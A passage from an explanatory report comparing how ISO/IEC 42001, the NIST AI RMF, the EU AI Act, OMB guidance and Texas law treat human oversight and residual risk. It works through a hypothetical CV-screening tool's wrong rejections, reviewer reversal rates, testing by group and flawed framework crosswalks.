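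Both arguments can be right, because they concern different claims. Green's objection applies when a company or agency says that a system is safe enough because a person oversees it. That is a factual claim about residual risk, and whoever makes it should have evidence. A right to appeal a system's decision does not depend on proof that reviewers catch most errors, and neither does a right to appeal a court's judgment. But because few people use a right of appeal, its existence should not count as evidence that a system's errors get corrected.

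### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares, for Article 14 of the AI Act, the two main ways an authority can get such evidence.

With a checklist, an auditor confirms that certain measures are in place. Langer and colleagues give examples such as a stop button, adequate training on the system's limitations, and a warning to the overseer about the tendency to trust AI too much. An auditor could go through such a list in a day, and a small company could prepare for it without hiring a psychologist. However, the participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had received a warning about discrimination, and the doctors in Pakistan had received training, so both groups would have passed the relevant items on a checklist.

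Longer checklists would help only up to a point. Langer and colleagues note that one could keep adding items indefinitely, such as the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift. They also warn that without concrete standards, a company can justify almost any arrangement afterward as the best possible one.

In an experiment, overseers work with the system while researchers record whether they detect its errors, intervene when necessary and overrule it correctly. Researchers can also compare designs, such as two ways of displaying an explanation. These experiments measure what Article 14 is meant to achieve, but they take a lot of time. If the X-ray software misranks one urgent scan in 100, researchers would need about 4,000 urgent scans to observe 40 naturally occurring errors. At two minutes per scan, a radiologist would need more than 130 hours to review them. If she caught 30 of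 the 40 errors, her true detection rate could still plausibly be between 60% and 86%.

Researchers can save time by planting errors, as in the Spanish agency's "forced error" mode, but radiologists would be more alert than usual during the test, which would make the hospital's oversight look better than it is. It is more realistic to hide a few old scans with known diagnoses among each week's work, in a copy of the queue that cannot affect patients, and collect the results over several months.

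Results also go out of date. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 2018 study in which judges in Kentucky changed their decisions when they received a risk tool but later drifted back towards their earlier habits, so a test in the first month would have been misleading about the third year. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) gives recommendations for experiments that follow people as they use an algorithm repeatedly. But repeated tests cost more, and Langer and colleagues point out that nobody has settled whether a software update or a change of staff should require a new one. A result from one hospital may also not hold in another with fewer radiologists.

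An experiment also needs an agreed right answer, which often doesn't exist when the question is whether a shortlist was fair.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, with an experiment where a checklist gives no clear result. It would be better to consider the stakes too. A checklist is enough to establish that a stop button exists and works. But where a provider relies on overseers to reduce a serious risk to an acceptable level, a clear checklist result cannot replace measuring how many errors they catch. The draft European standard's clause on testing for automation bias could require this measurement if the final text calls for real users and a pass mark.

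Companies could share the cost of testing. The supplier of the X-ray software could test its standard display once with radiologists from several hospitals, and each hospital could then run a smaller check of its own staffing and workload. Small employers that use the same hiring tool could also share a test.

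## One hiring tool under each set of rules

Suppose an employer buys a tool from the screening company and uses it on 10,000 job applications. The tool passes 3,000 applicants on to recruiters and rejects 7,000. Of those rejections, 350 (5%) are wrong, meaning that the applicant met the employer's stated requirements. The tool and its figures are invented to compare what each instrument would require of the same system.

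### What reviewing the rejections achieves

Recruiters could check all 7,000 rejections, which would take 350 hours at three minutes each. Reviewers often defer to a tool, so suppose the recruiters reverse only 30% of the wrong rejections. They would correct 105 and leave 245 in place.

The employer could save time by showing recruiters only the 700 rejections, a tenth of the total, that the tool flags as least certain. The result then depends on how many of the 350 errors are among those 700. The table assumes 60%, and includes a random tenth of the rejections for comparison.

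| What recruiters review | Hours | Wrong rejections they see | Corrected | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 350 |
| All 7,000 rejections | 350 | 350 | 105 | 245 |
| 700 flagged rejections | 35 | 210 | 63 | 287 |
| 700 rejections chosen at random | 35 | 35 | 10 or 11 | About 340 |

With flagging, recruiters correct six times as many errors per hour of review. It may also keep them more alert, because nearly one in three flagged rejections is wrong, compared with one in 20 of all rejections. If they spent ten minutes on each flagged application and this raised their reversal rate to 50%, they would correct 105 errors in about 117 hours, as many as the full review would correct in three times as long.

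But nobody would look at the other 6,300 rejections, which include 140 wrong ones. If the tool is often wrong when it is confident, the flags will catch far fewer than 60% of the errors. The employer could check by having experienced recruiters assess 630 of the unflagged rejections without seeing the tool's answer. They should find about 14 wrong rejections. If they found 30, that would suggest about 300 errors among all the unflagged rejections, and the flags would be little better than chance.

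Reviewers also reverse some correct rejections. If they reversed 2% of the 6,650, they would send 133 unsuitable applicants forward along with the 105 suitable ones. An employer that saw only the interviews might conclude that the review was a waste of time.

### A record that reduces the risk and one that retains it

The employer could record its risk response in either of these ways.

| Entry | Reducing the risk | Retaining the risk |
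|---|---|---|
| Risk | The tool rejects applicants who meet the requirements | Same |
| Effect on applicants | They lose the chance of a job | Same |
| Effect on the employer | Vacancies stay open longer, and applicants may sue | Same |
| Estimated level | 350 wrong rejections per 10,000 applications | Same |
| Limit set in advance | 250 | 400 |
| Response | Mitigate: recruiters review every rejection | Accept: review would take 350 hours |
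| Expected residual risk | 245 | 350 |
| Approved by | Head of recruitment | Head of recruitment |
| Next review | In six months, or when the supplier changes the model | Same |

Both records could form part of a system that conforms to ISO/IEC 42001 if the employer also had a Statement of Applicability, an impact assessment and the other required documents. An auditor would have reason to object if the employer had raised its limit from 250 to 400 after seeing the estimate. But an employer that chose 400 at the start has followed the standard, even if most applicants would find the figure outrageous.

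Both also fit NIST's outcome on risk responses, MANAGE 1.3. To achieve MANAGE 1.4 as well, the organisation would tell the recruiters, but not necessarily the applicants, that the tool wrongly rejects 350 people.

Neither record shows why the tool makes these mistakes or who suffers most from them. ISO's impact assessment should show who is affected, but the employer may still accept the risk.

### What the AI Act requires before anyone relies on review

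In the EU, deciding to retain the risk will not be enough once the high-risk rules start to apply to hiring tools on 2 December 2027. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies CV-screening software as high-risk under point 4(a) of Annex III. The screening company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. An employer that built such a tool for its own use, under its own name, would be both.

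#### A design change

The screening company has to start with the cause of the errors. Suppose it finds that 230 of the 350 wrong rejections involve applicants who took a career break, which the tool treats as a lack of recent experience. If the company can correct this, Article 9 requires it to do so rather than rely on the employer's recruiters.

The correction would leave 120 wrong rejections, about half the 245 that remain after 350 hours of reviewing the uncorrected tool's rejections. If recruiters then reviewed every rejection and still reversed 30% of the wrong ones, they would reverse 36 and leave 84.

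#### Testing by group

The European Commission's text of Article 9 requires the company to test the tool against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The error rate depends heavily on the metric chosen. The original 350 errors are 3.5% of all applications and 5% of rejections. If all 3,000 applicants who got through were suitable, the errors are also 10.4% of the 3,350 suitable applicants. Only this last figure measures how likely the tool is to reject a suitable applicant.

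The overall figure can also hide a difference between groups. Suppose half the suitable applicants are women, but 250 women and 100 men were wrongly rejected.

| | Wrong rejections of women | Wrong rejections of men |
|---|---|---|
| Original tool | 250 (14.9% of suitable women) | 100 (6.0% of suitable men) |
| Original tool, with every rejection reviewed | 175 (10.4%) | 70 (4.2%) |
| Corrected tool, with no review | 70 (4.2%) | 50 (3.0%) |

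Review by recruiters helps both groups, but the recruiters reverse the same share of errors for each, so a suitable woman is still two and a half times as likely as a suitable man to be wrongly rejected. The design change removes most of this gap, but the company should still investigate the rest.

Testing by ethnicity or disability requires data that EU law treats as especially sensitive. The 2026 amendment gives companies more freedom to use such data to detect and correct bias, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the change as covering only "certain" processing, so the screening company would need to check the conditions before collecting this data.

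#### Means to override

Recruiters must be able to reverse a rejection and stop the tool safely. Nannini and colleagues describe recruitment agents that rank candidates and draft rejection emails. If this tool also sent the emails immediately, a recruiter who reversed a rejection the next day might find that the candidate had already accepted another job. The tool should therefore hold each email until any review is over. If recruiters stop the tool, every application should remain in a list they can read themselves.

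The company might want the tool to learn from the recruiters' corrections. This would be risky because the recruiters reverse only 105 of the 350 wrong rejections. They appear to confirm the other 245, and the tool would learn to repeat those mistakes. Nannini and colleagues also argue that learning after deployment may count as a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee and test it. The company might then have to repeat its conformity assessment.

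#### Trained overseers with enough time

The employer must provide competent, trained and supported reviewers with authority to overrule the tool. A recruiter who spends three minutes on each rejection and can concentrate for five hours a day would need 70 working days to check all 7,000. If the employer gives her two weeks, she has about 26 seconds for each application, which leaves her little chance to use her authority to reverse the tool's decisions.

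The European Commission's text of Article 26 also requires the employer to ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. An employer that told the tool to look for five years of unbroken experience when the job did not need it would arguably breach this duty and bring back the fault that the screening company had just removed. If the employer also uses the tool for internal promotions, it must first inform the affected workers and their representatives.

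The Act's definition of a serious incident, set out in full by Osborne Clarke, includes breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. If the employer finds that the tool has caused unlawful sex discrimination, it may therefore have to inform the screening company immediately, and then the distributor and the authorities. Recording the discrimination as an accepted risk would not remove this duty.

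If an employer reviews only the flagged tenth, nobody considers the other 6,300 rejections, so they are solely automated decisions. The employer must then also bring them within one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies.

#### A justified residual risk

If the screening company calls the remaining risk acceptable because only 84 suitable applicants would lose out, it is assuming that every employer reviews every rejection. If an employer reviews only a flagged tenth of rejections, and those flagged still include 60% of the errors, about 98 wrong rejections remain. If it reviews none, 120 remain.

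The company also needs evidence for the 30% reversal rate. JRC expects the harmonised standards to set criteria for testing whether oversight measures reduce risk, with real people where necessary. Until a suitable standard is available, the company would be wise to judge the tool on its 120 errors without review, and to count only measured corrections.

In an honest justification, the company might state that it removed the career-break fault, tested three other designs that performed no better, and is still working on a remaining difference of 1.2 percentage points between women and men. It would also explain why it considers 120 errors acceptable, perhaps by comparing them with the mistakes recruiters make without the tool. An authority could still disagree, but it would have specific claims to dispute.

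### A US federal agency and a Texas employer

Under OMB's memorandum, the tool would be presumed high-impact if a US federal agency used its output as a principal basis for rejecting applicants. The agency might argue, following the Office of Personnel Management's advice, that officials independently review the rejections. If officials review only the flagged tenth, this argument fails for the other 6,300 rejected applicants, whose rejections nobody sees. Even if officials reviewed every rejection, their independence would be doubtful if they reversed 30% of the wrong rejections but would have spotted most of the wrong ones without seeing the tool's answer.

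If the tool is high-impact, the agency must apply OMB's seven practices, unless its chief AI officer waives some of them. An official could still sign an assessment that accepted 245 wrong rejections.

A private employer in Texas has much more freedom. State AI law does not require it to review any rejections, and the difference between 250 wrongly rejected women and 100 wrongly rejected men would not by itself prove intent to discriminate. The employer may therefore not have violated that law, in which case it would not need the safe harbour.

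The safe harbour would matter if, for example, an internal review uncovered a message asking the supplier to penalise career breaks to keep mothers out. The employer would want to show that it had substantially complied with NIST's framework or a similar one. Its record of the decision to retain the risk could count in its favour, because the framework allows organisations to accept risks. But the protection covers only the Texas act, so a rejected woman could still sue under federal discrimination law.

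### The instruments side by side

The table compares how the instruments would apply to this tool. It leaves out the OCC's framework for bank examiners, as well as California's SB 53 and the EU code of practice, which concern the most powerful general-purpose models.

| Instrument | Whose risk counts | May the risk simply be accepted? | Who sets the acceptable level | Compulsory oversight functions | What must be recorded | Who checks | What follows a breach |
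|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation's objectives, with a separate assessment of effects on people | Yes, if a designated manager approves | The organisation | None | Risk and impact assessments, treatment, Statement of Applicability | An outside auditor, if the organisation wants a certificate | Possible loss of the certificate or a contract |
| NIST AI RMF | People, organisations, society and the planet | Yes | The organisation, unless another rule sets it | None; a means of deactivation is an optional outcome | Nothing; documentation is optional | The organisation itself | Nothing under the framework |
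| AI Act: screening company | People's health, safety and fundamental rights | No; feasible design changes come first | The company, but an authority can disagree | Understanding and monitoring, awareness of automation bias, interpretation, override, stop | Technical documentation, including tests and risk management | The company before sale, an authority afterwards | Correction, withdrawal or a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
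| AI Act: employer | Same | No; it must suspend use if it has reason to think the tool presents a risk as the Act defines it | The employer judges first, then an authority | Competent, trained and supported people with authority | Logs under its control, for at least six months | An authority | An order to act, or a fine of up to the same amount |
| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | People's rights, safety and access to services, and critical assets | Yes, if an official signs, but use must stop if proper mitigation is impossible | The agency | Suitable oversight; a fail-safe where practicable; appeal when appropriate | Impact assessment, waivers, inventory entry | The agency, OMB and inspectors general | Use must stop, with no set penalty |
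| Texas act | People harmed by the misuses it bans | Yes, unless the conduct is banned | The company | None | Nothing in advance, but the safe harbour requires evidence | The attorney general | 60 days to cure, then $10,000 to $200,000 per violation, plus daily penalties |

The two companies face the same maximum fines under the AI Act because the penalty article in *Chapter XII* covers the duties of both providers and deployers.

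### Matching headings and different duties

Organisations subject to several sets of rules often use a crosswalk, which matches the provisions of one document with those of another. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* calls the crosswalks now in common use "both incomplete and, in places, misleading". NIST lists many of them on its *Crosswalk Documents* page, but warns that a listing doesn't mean either document comprehensively covers the other.

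A crosswalk that Microsoft supplied and NIST hosts matches the framework with the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. It pairs MANAGE 1.3, on responding to risk, with four ISO clauses, including risk treatment. That is a fair match for planning, and either of the employer's records would satisfy both documents. But the row omits clause 8.3, which requires the organisation to carry out its plan. If the employer recorded that recruiters would review 7,000 rejections and then assigned no recruiters, it would still meet the wording of MANAGE 1.3 but would violate the ISO standard.

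The match for MANAGE 2.4, on deactivating a system, is weaker. The crosswalk pairs it with four passages from Annex B, on intended use, information for users, technical documentation and responsible design. These passages are guidance, so an employer could hold an ISO certificate while using a tool that nobody can stop halfway through a batch of applications. The crosswalk also contains slips. For example, one row gives passage B.3.2 the title "Management review inputs", while another gives its correct title, on roles and responsibilities.

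Some crosswalks are too general to mislead anyone about details. For example, one supplied by the US standards committee INCITS/AI and hosted by NIST (2025) matches the entire Govern function with headings in ISO/IEC 23894 such as leadership and allocating resources. A manager can use it to find the right chapter, but not to determine whether the employer may accept 350 wrong rejections.

*EU AI Act ↔ NIST AI RMF Cross-Reference* is riskier to rely on, because it matches a binding law with a voluntary framework. For the duty to mitigate risk under Article 9, it suggests "risk treatment documentation". The record that retains the risk is exactly that, yet the screening company would have left the career-break fault in place. Three of its other entries would also cause trouble:

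- It places the ability to override or suspend a system under the fourth category of Manage. That category mentions override in monitoring plans, but the outcome on means of deactivation is MANAGE 2.4.
- For performance in specific groups, it cites a fifth category of Measure, which does not exist. NIST covers fairness in MEASURE 2.11.
- It still gives August 2026 as the date for most high-risk duties.

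The same document calls a completed and documented NIST cycle "strong evidence for self-assessment conformity". Parts of the cycle, such as test results, would be useful evidence, but an organisation can complete the cycle by accepting a risk that Article 9 requires it to reduce. JRC also points out that documents containing only guidance can't support a presumption of conformity, so the screening company would have to prove that it met each requirement.

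*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) maps the Act's duties more carefully, turning them into checks that an assessor can carry out. To check human oversight, an assessor confirms that a person can take control of the system at any time, which would quickly expose a missing override. But Buscemi and colleagues classify all seven of their oversight checks as controls on processes rather than tests of performance. A tool whose reviewers miss 245 of 350 errors could therefore pass all seven. Three of the seven concern users' consent and preferences, which Article 14 does not mention. None of the nine checks under Article 9 explicitly covers whether the provider made every feasible design change. Buscemi and colleagues say that their mapping is not exhaustive, and they include a useful separate test of fairness across protected groups.

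Even *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* makes this kind of mistake when it matches Article 14 with "Annex A oversight controls" in ISO/IEC 42001. The standard mentions human oversight by name only in the guidance of Annex B.

### Work that serves several instruments

The instruments overlap where they need the same facts. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* gives the example of a bank that uses the same model documentation, bias evaluations and decision logs for ISO certification, its own risk management and the AI Act. Reusing the hiring tool's records also saves work.

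| Piece of work | Where it can count | What to add so that it counts everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Test of wrong rejections by group | ISO impact assessment; NIST MEASURE 2.11; AI Act testing; OMB testing | Metrics and thresholds set before the test, for the AI Act |
| Log of the tool's decisions and recruiters' reversals | ISO control A.6.2.8; NIST MEASURE 2.4; AI Act logging and monitoring; OMB monitoring | Storage for at least six months, for the AI Act |
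| Assessment of effects on applicants | ISO clause 6.1.4; NIST MAP 5.1; AI Act risk analysis; OMB impact assessment | Review by somebody who did not help develop the tool, for OMB |
| Training for recruiters | ISO clause 7.2; NIST MAP 3.4; AI Act Article 26; OMB training | Practice in using the override and recognising automation bias |

Another INCITS/AI crosswalk hosted by NIST (2025) supports part of this. It matches ISO/IEC 42005's guidance on allocating responsibilities and approving an impact assessment with NIST's outcomes on accountability. An employer could therefore name the people responsible and record their approval in one document, and file it under both.

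Organisations should design shared work to meet the strictest requirement first. A group test that meets the AI Act's conditions will normally achieve the NIST outcome too. A test designed for NIST may have no threshold set in advance, and the company can't honestly add one after seeing the results. Starting with the strictest requirement still always leaves some separate work. Freshfields notes that some ISO provisions, including top management's duty to establish an AI policy, have no equivalent in the AI Act. A screening company with a perfect technical file would still need to write that policy before an auditor could certify the company.
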